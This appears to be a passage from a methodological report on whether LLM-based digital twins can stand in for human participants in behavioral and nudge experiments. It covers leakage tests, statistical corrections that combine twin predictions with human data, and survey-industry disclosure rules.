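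The Allais problem shows what a hyper-rational answer looks like. In its classic form, the first lottery offers either a sure \$1 million or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of \$5 million, an 89 percent chance of \$1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second offers either an 11 percent chance of \$1 million or a 10 percent chance of \$5 million. Write $u$ for the value a person places on an amount in millions, with $u(0) = 0$. Someone who prefers the sure million must have

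$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1), \quad\text{or}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5).$$

The right-hand inequality is also the condition for preferring the smaller prize in the second lottery, so a consistent person makes the safer choice both times or the riskier choice both times. Many people take the sure million and then gamble on the five million in the second lottery. Every twin made the safer choice on both forms, which is consistent but matches neither the people nor the published finding.

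The vaccine question is similar. The vaccine kills 5 percent of those who take it and prevents a flu that has a 10 percent chance of killing them, so accepting it halves the risk of death. Many people would still rather not cause the death themselves. The twins' answers could reflect hyper-rationality or greater trust in the medical profession, which Toubia and colleagues suspect twins have. The outcome bias question is also about a doctor, and twins sided with the doctor there too. Using the same probabilities in a story without medicine would help separate the two explanations.

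But hyper-rationality can't explain the effects the twins did reproduce. A perfectly logical twin would not rate someone as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. It also would not change its attitude to risk when only the wording changed.

Perhaps the best evidence against simple recall comes from the base-rate problem, in which people are told that a group contains either 30 or 70 engineers and then judge whether someone described to them is an engineer. In the classic study, the number made no difference to people's judgments. In the Twin-2K-500 panel, it affected the judgments of both people and their twins. A twin repeating the published finding would have ignored the number. But a hyper-rational twin would use it, so the twins may have matched people by coincidence.

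#### The same tasks on six other models

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* ran these 16 experiments on twins running on six other models, and the number of effects reproduced varied widely. The twins reproduced 5 effects with Gemma-4-31B-it, 6 each with Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b, 7 each with two versions of DeepSeek V3, and 11 with DeepSeek V4-Flash.

Twins on all six models showed the Linda effect, and none showed probability matching. The framing effect, which GPT-4.1 mini's twins had reproduced, appeared on only one of the six models, and the sunk cost effect reversed on five. On three models, between 93 and nearly 100 percent of twins gave 54 as the number of African countries. On five models, the twins' vaccine refusal rates were between 0.2 and 9.4 percent.

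All of these models were almost certainly trained on text about all of these experiments. If that were enough to produce an effect, the models would agree with one another much more than they do. Evidently, a model trained on a finding won't necessarily act on it when a prompt tells it to answer as a particular person.

Zhang and Ma explain differently why some biases survive. The description of Linda, a bright woman concerned with social justice, makes "feminist" a likely continuation, so the model's ordinary word associations lead it to the human error. No such association leads it to a wrong number of African countries. Zhang and Ma also suggest that the later stage of training, which rewards helpful and correct answers, suppresses intuitive mistakes.

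For someone testing nudges, this suggests looking at how each nudge is supposed to work. Twins may respond to a nudge that works through what a text brings to mind, but one that depends on people miscalculating or not knowing a fact is more likely to fail on them. This is a guess based on a few dozen results, and DeepSeek V4-Flash, which showed most of the biases, is an exception.

### Five published experiments with richer twins

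Including interviews and survey answers in a twin's profile might help. Park and colleagues chose five published experiments from a large replication project, all of which about 1,000 participants could test adequately. One examined how a person's apparent intentions affect the blame they receive, and another how fairness affects emotions. All 1,052 participants and their twins, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, took part.

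Across the five experiments, the sizes of the twins' effects correlated at 0.92 with the sizes of people's effects. With only five data points, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.99, using the usual approximation (the same conversion to $z$ that the mega-study uses for averaging correlations).

The twins' effects were also much too large. Park and colleagues measure an effect by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The median overestimate was a factor of 8.2 for twins given only demographics, 5.2 for twins given the interview, and 4.9 for twins given both the interview and survey answers. As in the advertising experiment, answers that vary too little inflate $d$. But on the General Social Survey, the answers of the twins given the most data had 87 percent of the spread of people's answers, which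 would inflate $d$ by only about 15 percent. Unless these twins' answers were far more uniform in the experiments, most of the excess comes from the interventions shifting their answers too much.

The fifth experiment is the most interesting for premise 4, because the intervention had almost no effect on people ($d = 0.04$, $p = 0.52$). Twins given only demographics showed a significant effect of 0.23, while twins given survey answers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, −0.16. Twins given an interview, or both an interview and survey answers, showed no significant effect, like people. With a thin profile, the model may have relied on the published result or on what seemed plausible from the text. A richer record appears to have helped, though a single experiment can't establish that.

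All five experiments were published before Opus 5.5 was trained, so the high correlation can't show how well these twins would do with an experiment that was new to the model.

### Seventy experiments on generic samples

The strongest evidence that simulated effects can carry over to new interventions comes from a 2026 *Nature* study, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, that did not use digital twins. Her team collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, the experimental text and the question, and had it estimate how each person would answer. They then predicted each effect by subtracting the average simulated answer in one condition from the average in another.

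The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for the many experiments that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage can't explain the model's success on those. It also stayed high when open-weight models replaced GPT-4.

The correlation of 0.85 that Gui and Toubia cite for this project comes from a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, which reported 0.90 for unpublished studies. These figures apply only to that version, which used a slightly different archive with 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

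The predicted effects were too large, by about a factor of two according to an account of the *Nature* study by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. He also notes that all of the experiments were text-based surveys in the United States, and that the predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

The team then tried a harder set of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy is usually one large experiment that compares many interventions on the same outcome, though Peng and colleagues use the word for 19 separate studies. The correlations were lower than before but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

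### Why the successes and the failures can both be real

GPT-4 predicted hundreds of effects well, and twins on a later model got defaults, decoys and an accuracy nudge badly wrong. Part of the reason is the way the two projects keep score. A correlation across many pooled experiments rewards a model for predicting which experiments have large effects and which have small ones, and this can hide mistakes inside each experiment. Here is an invented example with two experiments and three messages in each:

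| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A, people | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Experiment A, model | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Experiment B, people | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Experiment B, model | 26 | 24 | 22 |

The correlation across all six messages is 0.95, but the model ranks the messages backward within each experiment, so an agency that used it to choose a message would pick the worst one both times. The model correctly predicts only that B's topic is easier to move than A's. An agency testing three versions of one letter needs the ranking within an experiment, which is closer to what a megastudy measures. The lower correlations in the 15 megastudies are consistent with this, although other differences between the two archives could also explain them.

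The twins in the mega-study would also look better by a coarser standard. Their effects had the same sign as people's in 12 of the 15 comparisons set out earlier for defaults, decoys, primes and similar interventions. They looked bad because of the size of their effects, which correlations don't measure.

Generic samples also have an easier task than twins, because errors about particular kinds of people can cancel in an average effect. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that a simulated sample has to resemble the human one in traits, beliefs and ways of answering, and has to respond to the intervention as people do. They argue that the second requirement may be easier to meet, because the scenario text includes the intervention itself, whereas no profile describes the full mixture of traits in a population.

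Zhu and colleagues simulated three foreign-policy experiments using GPT-4o and profiles based on survey answers. One experiment described the response to an epidemic in terms of lives saved or lives lost, one concerned whether a costly military incident was deliberate, and one attributed the same proposal to different authors. The simulated participants matched people's results in all three when deciding alone. In discussion groups, and in groups where a leader decided after hearing advisers, the effects had the same direction as in people in five of six comparisons, but their sizes differed. The human experiments date from 2022, and the epidemic question is a variant of one of the best-known problems in psychology, so leakage from the training data may have contributed to the match. Zhu and colleagues recommend such simulations for deciding which interventions to test on people.

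The kind of intervention probably matters as well. Many survey experiments give people an argument or a piece of information and then ask about the same topic, so a model can infer from the text which way the argument pushes. Defaults and decoys contain no argument and work through inertia or comparisons that people make without noticing. The *Nature* study shows that simulated samples generalize to new interventions of the kinds in its archive. It gives less reason to expect the same for nudges that rely on inattention, where the mega-study found some of its worst errors.

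### Training on past experiments

If a model predicts responses to new interventions poorly because it has learned too little about how people respond, more examples might help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million individual responses from 400,491 participants in 210 openly available experiments, and fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B on it.

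On studies that were not in its training data, the model's predicted distributions of answers were 36 percent closer to people's than its base model's were. Another version of the paper reports 26 percent, and a 13 percent advantage over GPT-4o. When the model was trained on some conditions of a study and tested on the others, the improvement was 71 percent.

That last result suggests a distinction, missing from premise 4, between a new version of a letter that the agency has already tested on people and a new kind of intervention. The new version differs less from what has been tested, and a model trained on the first letter's results should do much better with it. This requires the agency to have human results for the first letter. Neither a closer match to the distribution of human answers nor high accuracy guarantees a closer estimate of the treatment effect.

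Training on past experiments adds another source of leakage, since the same study can end up in both the training and test sets. Researchers usually guard against this by assigning each whole study to one set. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) does this with experiments from psychology and management, using 63 of them for training.

### How to test for leakage

The cleanest test uses results that appeared after the model's training data ended. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) started from economists' preregistered experiment plans and looked for results that first became public in 2026. She gave each model only the plan, with no internet access, and asked for a numerical forecast of each effect. For GPT-6 Astra, whose maker gives a training cutoff of April 30, 2026, she used papers that appeared from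 May onward.

A model may have seen the results of a paper published after its training cutoff, because economists present results in talks and abstracts long before publication. Vivalt searched for these earlier disclosures and excluded a paper if she found any. She also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers she kept but reported results for some of the papers she had excluded, so the question can detect at least some leakage.

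Finally, she removed the papers whose results each model had forecast best, reasoning that leaked results would produce unusually small errors. Even after she dropped about half of the papers, the forecasts beat a simple benchmark, the average effect in the other papers.

GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations over 862 questions from 21 papers. Their average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the benchmark and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Vivalt asked the model what an experiment would find, as one would ask an expert, rather than asking it to answer as a particular person. An agency that only wants to know the average effect of its form could ask the model this directly and skip the twins. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the mega-study's experiments.

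Zhang and Ma propose another test, in which invented facts replace real ones. If the twins' answers move toward an anchor when the question concerns a fictional league of nations, then they failed to do so on the UN question because they knew the right answer. The human participants would have to answer the fictional question too, since they may also respond differently to it.

Experiments where a new human result differs from the published one may be the most informative, because a model that recalls the published result would then give a different answer from one that predicts how people respond. The mega-study includes two such cases, the donation default and the accuracy nudge on entertaining headlines, and in both the twins agreed with the published finding. In a third case, the base-rate problem, they agreed with the new human result. Three cases are weak evidence, but researchers could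 collect many more from replication projects, which regularly find that well-known effects are smaller than first reported or absent.

The mega-study is a weaker test for newer models. Peng and colleagues ran its experiments between April and June 2025 on a version of GPT-4.1 dated April 14, 2025, so that model can't have trained on the human answers. They have since put the answers online, and any later model may have trained on them. If a later model matches the people better than GPT-4.1 did, leakage will be one possible reason. Avoiding this problem would take new experiments on the same panel, which only Peng and colleagues can run because, for privacy reasons, they can't share the details needed to contact its members.

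## Combining twins with human participants

An agency that tests its donor form on people can also use their twins to make its estimate of the effect more precise. The effect still comes from people's answers, so the estimate is right on average however wrong the twins are. None of the four premises has to hold. If a twin reads a poor description of a picture, the agency only loses some precision.

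### Correcting the twins with people's answers

The agency randomly assigns people to the two forms as usual. It also runs every participant's twin through both forms, and then works out three numbers:

1. The twin effect is the average, over all the twins, of the answer to the opt-out form minus the answer to the opt-in form.
2. The opt-out error is the average, over the people who got the opt-out form, of the person's answer minus the twin's answer to that form.
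3. The opt-in error is the same average for the people who got the opt-in form.

The estimate is the twin effect, plus the opt-out error, minus the opt-in error. With $n$ participants, of whom $n_1$ got the opt-out form and $n_0$ the opt-in form, that is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all}}\left[\hat Y_i(1) - \hat Y_i(0)\right] + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{opt-out}}\left[Y_i - \hat Y_i(1)\right] - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{opt-in}}\left[Y_i - \hat Y_i(0)\right].$$

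The four invented people again answer 20, 30, 40 and 50 with the opt-in form and 10 points more with the opt-out form. This time their twins overstate their willingness a little with the opt-in form and far more with the opt-out form, so the twins show an effect of 40 points.

| Person | Form received | Person's answer | Twin, opt-in | Twin, opt-out | Person minus twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
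| 1 | Opt-in | 20 | 25 | 65 | −5 |
| 2 | Opt-out | 40 | 35 | 75 | −35 |
| 3 | Opt-in | 40 | 45 | 85 | −5 |
| 4 | Opt-out | 60 | 55 | 95 | −35 |

The opt-out error is −35 and the opt-in error is −5, so the estimate is $40 + (-35) - (-5) = 10$, which is the true effect. People's answers alone give $50 - 30 = 20$, because the more willing person of each pair happened to be in the opt-out group. If persons 1 and 3 had been in that group instead, people's answers alone would have given 0, but the corrected estimate would still have been 10.

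The twins helped here because they showed that the two groups were unequal to begin with. Rearranging the formula makes this visible:

$$\hat\tau = \left(\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0\right) + \left[\text{avg}_{\text{all}}\,\hat Y(1) - \text{avg}_{\text{opt-out}}\,\hat Y(1)\right] - \left[\text{avg}_{\text{all}}\,\hat Y(0) - \text{avg}_{\text{opt-in}}\,\hat Y(0)\right].$$

The first bracket is the ordinary difference between the two groups of people. The other two adjust it for how much each group's twins differ from the twins of all participants. The effect size the twins predict no longer appears in the expression. Actual digital twins match their people much less closely than these four do, so the adjustment is usually much rougher.

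The same arithmetic works on the mega-study's organ donation experiment. With the opt-in form, 57 percent of people and 54 percent of twins were donors. With the opt-out form, 61 percent of people and 88 percent of twins were. The twin effect is +34 points, and the errors (human minus twin) are −27 for opt-out and +3 for opt-in, which gives 34 − 27 − 3 = 4 points. This exactly matches the human result because group averages alone contain no information about chance imbalances.

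### What randomization guarantees

Random assignment makes the people who got the opt-out form a random sample of all the participants, so their twins' average error is an unbiased estimate of all the twins' average error on that form. The same goes for the opt-in form. The average of $\hat\tau$ over all possible assignments therefore equals the true average effect on these participants, whatever the twins predict.

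A single estimate can still be off by chance. The guarantee also covers only the people in the experiment, and only their average effect.

The guarantee fails if the predictions depend on what happened in the experiment. For example, if Ruth's record includes a comment she wrote after seeing the opt-out form, her twin has information about which form she got. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* recommends making the predictions only from information that existed before assignment. It also recommends fixing the procedure in advance, because a researcher could otherwise keep changing the prompt until the result becomes significant.

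### How much precision the twins add

Subtracting a bad prediction from a person's answer adds noise. If twins' answers vary as much as people's and correlate with them at $\rho$ within each form, the full correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by about $2(1-\rho)$. The correction therefore reduces the variance only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. At 0.2, it makes the variance 60 percent larger than using the human answers alone.

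The remedy is to subtract only a fraction $\beta$ of each prediction. The variance of what remains is

$$\text{Var}(Y - \beta\hat Y) = \text{Var}(Y) - 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(Y,\hat Y) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\hat Y),$$

which is smallest at $\beta = \text{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)/\text{Var}(\hat Y)$, where it equals $(1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(Y)$. This $\beta$ is just the slope from a regression of people's answers on their twins' answers, so the agency can do the whole correction by adding the twin's prediction to an ordinary regression of the answer on the form. If the twins are useless, the slope comes out near zero and the estimate goes back to the plain difference between the groups. Estimating the slope from the same data introduces a small bias, but it is negligible with several hundred people. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for their own method, CALM, which also reweights the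 predictions and approaches the true effect as the sample grows even when the predictions are biased.

| Correlation within each form | Variance, full correction | Variance, best weight | People needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.74 | 0.98 | 983 |
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 960 |
| 0.37 | 1.26 | 0.86 | 863 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 640 |

The mega-study's average correlation was 0.20, which saves 40 people in 1,000. Even that saving is probably optimistic, because part of the correlation came from people seeing different versions of a question, which doesn't help when everyone sees the same version. A conventional model trained on 650 people's answers stayed below 0.29 in the mega-study, a correlation that would save about 8 percent of participants. The 0.60 in the last row is close to the best result in the German household panel.

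### Twin predictions in the default experiments

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* tried these methods in its GPT-5.4 rerun of the two default experiments (600 people each). The last row uses no twins. Instead, GPT-5.4 read descriptions of the panel's questionnaire scores and, without seeing anyone's choices, picked ten that should matter for each choice. A ridge regression, which keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise, then made the predictions from those scores.

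| Method | Organ donation, effect | Change in variance | Green energy, effect | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | +4.4 points | – | +24.7 points | – |
| Full correction | +7.2 | +36% | +26.9 | +8% |
| Regression with the twin's prediction | +4.4 | −2.1% | +24.7 | −13.7% |
| Regression with predictions for both forms | +4.4 | −2.7% | +24.7 | −14.3% |
| The same, plus questionnaire scores | +4.4 | −4.5% | +24.7 | −16.4% |
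| Ten questionnaire scores, no twins | – | −4% | – | −14% |

The correction removed the bias. The uncorrected predictions put both effects at minus 20 points or lower, but every corrected estimate is within 3 points of the human result.

The gains in precision were small. Adding the twin's prediction improved precision as much as about 13 extra participants would for organ donation, and about 95 for green energy. Ten questionnaire scores did equally well for green energy and about twice as well for organ donation. The panel had filled in a scale on environmental attitudes, which makes the energy choice fairly predictable. It had answered no questions about organ donation, and a language model reading 127,000 characters of other answers could not make up for that.

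The paper's other experiments had similar results. In an email campaign with 42,613 customers, GPT-5.4's predictions reduced variance by 1.1 percent, and a ridge regression on eight facts about each customer reduced it by 2.9 percent. In a test of a search engine's ranking with 5,000 users, using a model to interpret their recent activity reduced variance by 1.3 percent, while using their earlier number of purchases or other conversions reduced it by 15.5 percent. The paper also cites Peter Schochet's review of eight large social science experiments, in which ordinary background variables reduced variance by a median of roughly 25 percent. So an agency that wants a more precise result should probably start by asking participants a few relevant questions before the experiment, although asking about donation might influence how they respond to the form.

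Language models seem to add more when the background information is text that a regression can't use directly. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, reanalyzed an experiment that made some scientific papers free to read and counted their citations. They had gpt-4o-mini compare the papers' abstracts, and in one setting the gain in precision was comparable to having nearly 50 percent more papers in the experiment.

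They also found that the model's answers varied too little, a problem that twins share. When they asked it whether each of 1,003 people charged with drug offenses would be arrested again, it answered no every time, which made the predictions useless. They then showed the model two defendants at a time, in both orders, asked which was more likely to reoffend, and scored each person by how often the model picked them. The same method might help with twins.

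### Adding twins of people who did not take part

So far each twin has belonged to a participant. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, go further and add predictions for people who never take the study. For each form, the estimated average is

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\bar S_{\text{pool}} - \bar S_{\text{participants}}\right),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the participants' average answer, $\bar S_{\text{participants}}$ is the average prediction for those same people, and $\bar S_{\text{pool}}$ is the average prediction for a much larger group. The weight $\lambda$ does the same job as $\beta$. The method is a version of prediction-powered inference, a general technique for combining a few real measurements with many predicted ones. Broska and colleagues also calculate an effective sample size, the number of people who would have given an equally precise result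 without any predictions.

Hullman and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. They also cite a study of two large social surveys that found gains of up to 14 percent.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, adapt the design to randomized experiments and prove that a family of such estimates is unbiased even in small samples. One of them, "difference-in-predictions," is the three-number calculation above with the twin effect taken from the larger pool. Their software also works out how to divide a budget. In the example in van Loon and Kanopka (2026), *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a researcher has $5,000, a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Spending everything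 on 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.0595. Recruiting 970 people and simulating 7,500 more under both conditions gives 0.0431, a reduction in variance of almost half.

That example uses artificial data in which predictions correlate with answers at about 0.77 in the treatment group and 0.64 in the control group. With a correlation of 0.20, the predictions could reduce the variance by at most about 4 percent, while giving up 30 participants to pay for the predictions would raise the variance by 3 percent. A researcher with twins like the mega-study's would do about as well spending the money on human participants.

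The extra twins must also describe people from the same population as the participants. Members of the Twin-2K-500 panel whom the researchers happened not to invite to a study would qualify, but members who declined might differ from those who accepted. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* objects that a mixed-subjects design estimates the effect on a mixture of people and simulations, whereas van Loon and Kanopka derive estimates of the effect on people. The formula supports van Loon and Kanopka as long as the two groups match, but the objection is fair if a researcher invents the extra profiles. In a talk, *Using LLMs as a Source of Behavioral Data*, van Loon (2026) described a project to build twins inside nationally representative panels, which would make matching groups easier to get.

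### Validation by resemblance

Many studies of simulated respondents instead show that a model's answers resemble people's on some tasks, then use the model in place of people on related ones. Hullman and colleagues call this the heuristic approach and contrast it with statistical calibration, their term for corrections like those above.

They argue that a researcher can simply substitute simulated answers for human ones only if there is no leakage and the model's errors don't distort the quantity of interest. For a treatment effect, the second condition amounts to premise 2, and it can't be established by showing that the model resembles people on other tasks. They cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared a model with people on tasks that were new to the model.

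From this they conclude that resemblance can justify exploratory work, such as deciding which ideas to test on people, but that confirming a nudge works on people requires human data and an explicit correction. Van Loon makes a related point about experiments that test a theory. The theory determines in advance which result matters, so a researcher can't just look for the largest simulated effect, and simulated answers alone are weak evidence.

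Exploratory use also risks false positives. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues' replication of 156 psychology and management studies, in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose 10 of an agency's 100 ideas work. A model with both rates would approve 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 useless ones, so an approved idea would be no more likely to work than one picked at random. These rates are the highest for any model and may not come from the same one. A model with fewer false positives would do better, but the agency would need human data to identify it. Screening by rank instead of significance avoids part of the problem, but Hullman and colleagues warn that simulated rankings are less precise than they look.

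Calibration also needs enough human participants to estimate the twins' errors reliably, and data from that many people may be sufficient on its own. Hullman and colleagues think the extra complexity is most likely to be worthwhile when precision matters a great deal and money is short, as with health interventions.

A correction from one nudge also can't be applied to another. Correcting the twins' green energy effect of at most 7 points with the errors from the organ donation experiment would have given at most $7 - 27 - 3 = -23$ points, when the effect on people was +25.

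Hullman and colleagues describe work by Manning and Horton, who define a complete set of possible tasks, randomly choose some for people to do, and use the results to estimate how well the model predicts people across the whole set. Choosing tasks at random serves the same purpose as randomly assigning people in an experiment, and the estimate is valid even if the model has memorized some of the tasks. It measures only average accuracy, so the model could still be badly wrong about a particular letter.

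### A procedure for piloting nudges on twins

Suppose the agency has written 40 letters inviting people to become donors and can test ten of the letters on people. The following proposed procedure combines the safeguards above, and its value would depend on the topic.

1. Write new letters instead of copying published ones, and keep any human results offline until the twins have answered, so that the model can't have trained on them.
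2. Decide in advance how the twins will earn their place, and register it along with the base model, the prompt and the analysis. Since the twins are there to pick letters, the standard should concern picking. For example, the five letters that twins respond to most should beat five random ones by at least 2 points in people. If the prompt needs tuning, tune it on other letters.
3. Run all 40 letters and a control letter on the twins, and again with an empty profile. If the empty profile picks the same five letters, the personal records have added nothing to the choice. Staff can also pick five, which costs little and shows whether the twins are better than the people who would otherwise decide.
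4. Test the twins' five letters, five random letters from the other 35 and the control letter on people. These are the anchor data.
5. Compare the two groups of five by the registered standard, and report the twins' error for each letter separately, as Laudy recommends.
6. Estimate the effect of each letter from people's answers, using twins' predictions and a few background questions in the regression.

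Step 4 is expensive because it needs about 1,075 people per letter, or nearly 12,000 in total, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in registrations from 42 to 48 percent. Comparing the twins' five letters with the random five is easier because each group pools more than 5,000 people, so the difference has a standard error of about 1 percentage point from sampling people. If the twins' letters do no better than the random ones, the agency still has a valid experiment on ten letters and knows not to use twins for the next batch on this topic.

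The agency should also publish the 30 letters it dropped and how the twins ranked them. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories routinely report how they used simulation to choose a design, along with the human result. With enough such reports, researchers could see how well simulated rankings predict human results in a given field.

### Rules from survey organizations

In June 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) added rules to its code of ethics on how researchers describe answers from digital twins. Model-generated responses do not count as coming from research participants, and anyone who includes them in a study of public opinion must identify them as AI-made. The code also reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for work that relies mainly on human respondents, so an agency that ran its form on 2,000 twins could not report that it had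 surveyed 2,000 people.

A month earlier, AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026) had proposed principles for evaluation and human oversight, and a framework for disclosing how a study used AI. The report covers three settings in which AI acts as a respondent, which Dominic Ricottone's wiki summarizes as testing a questionnaire before fieldwork, filling in missing answers afterward, and synthetic data. Testing questionnaires is the least controversial, since a simulated respondent can find a broken question even if its answers don't match any real person's.

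The main code of conduct for market research comes from the International Chamber of Commerce and Esomar, an international association of researchers. According to Daily Research News Online, the code's 2025 revision defines responsibilities for synthetic data and synthetic personas, emphasizes transparency and human oversight, and is mandatory for Esomar's members.

These rules mostly concern disclosure, so a twin experiment can follow them and still give the wrong effect. They do make clear how to report a mixed-subjects study. Broska and colleagues' moral dilemma data contained 10,000 human decisions, and the 100,000 predictions don't change that number. The effective sample size of 11,275 measures precision, so a report should list it separately from the number of human decisions.
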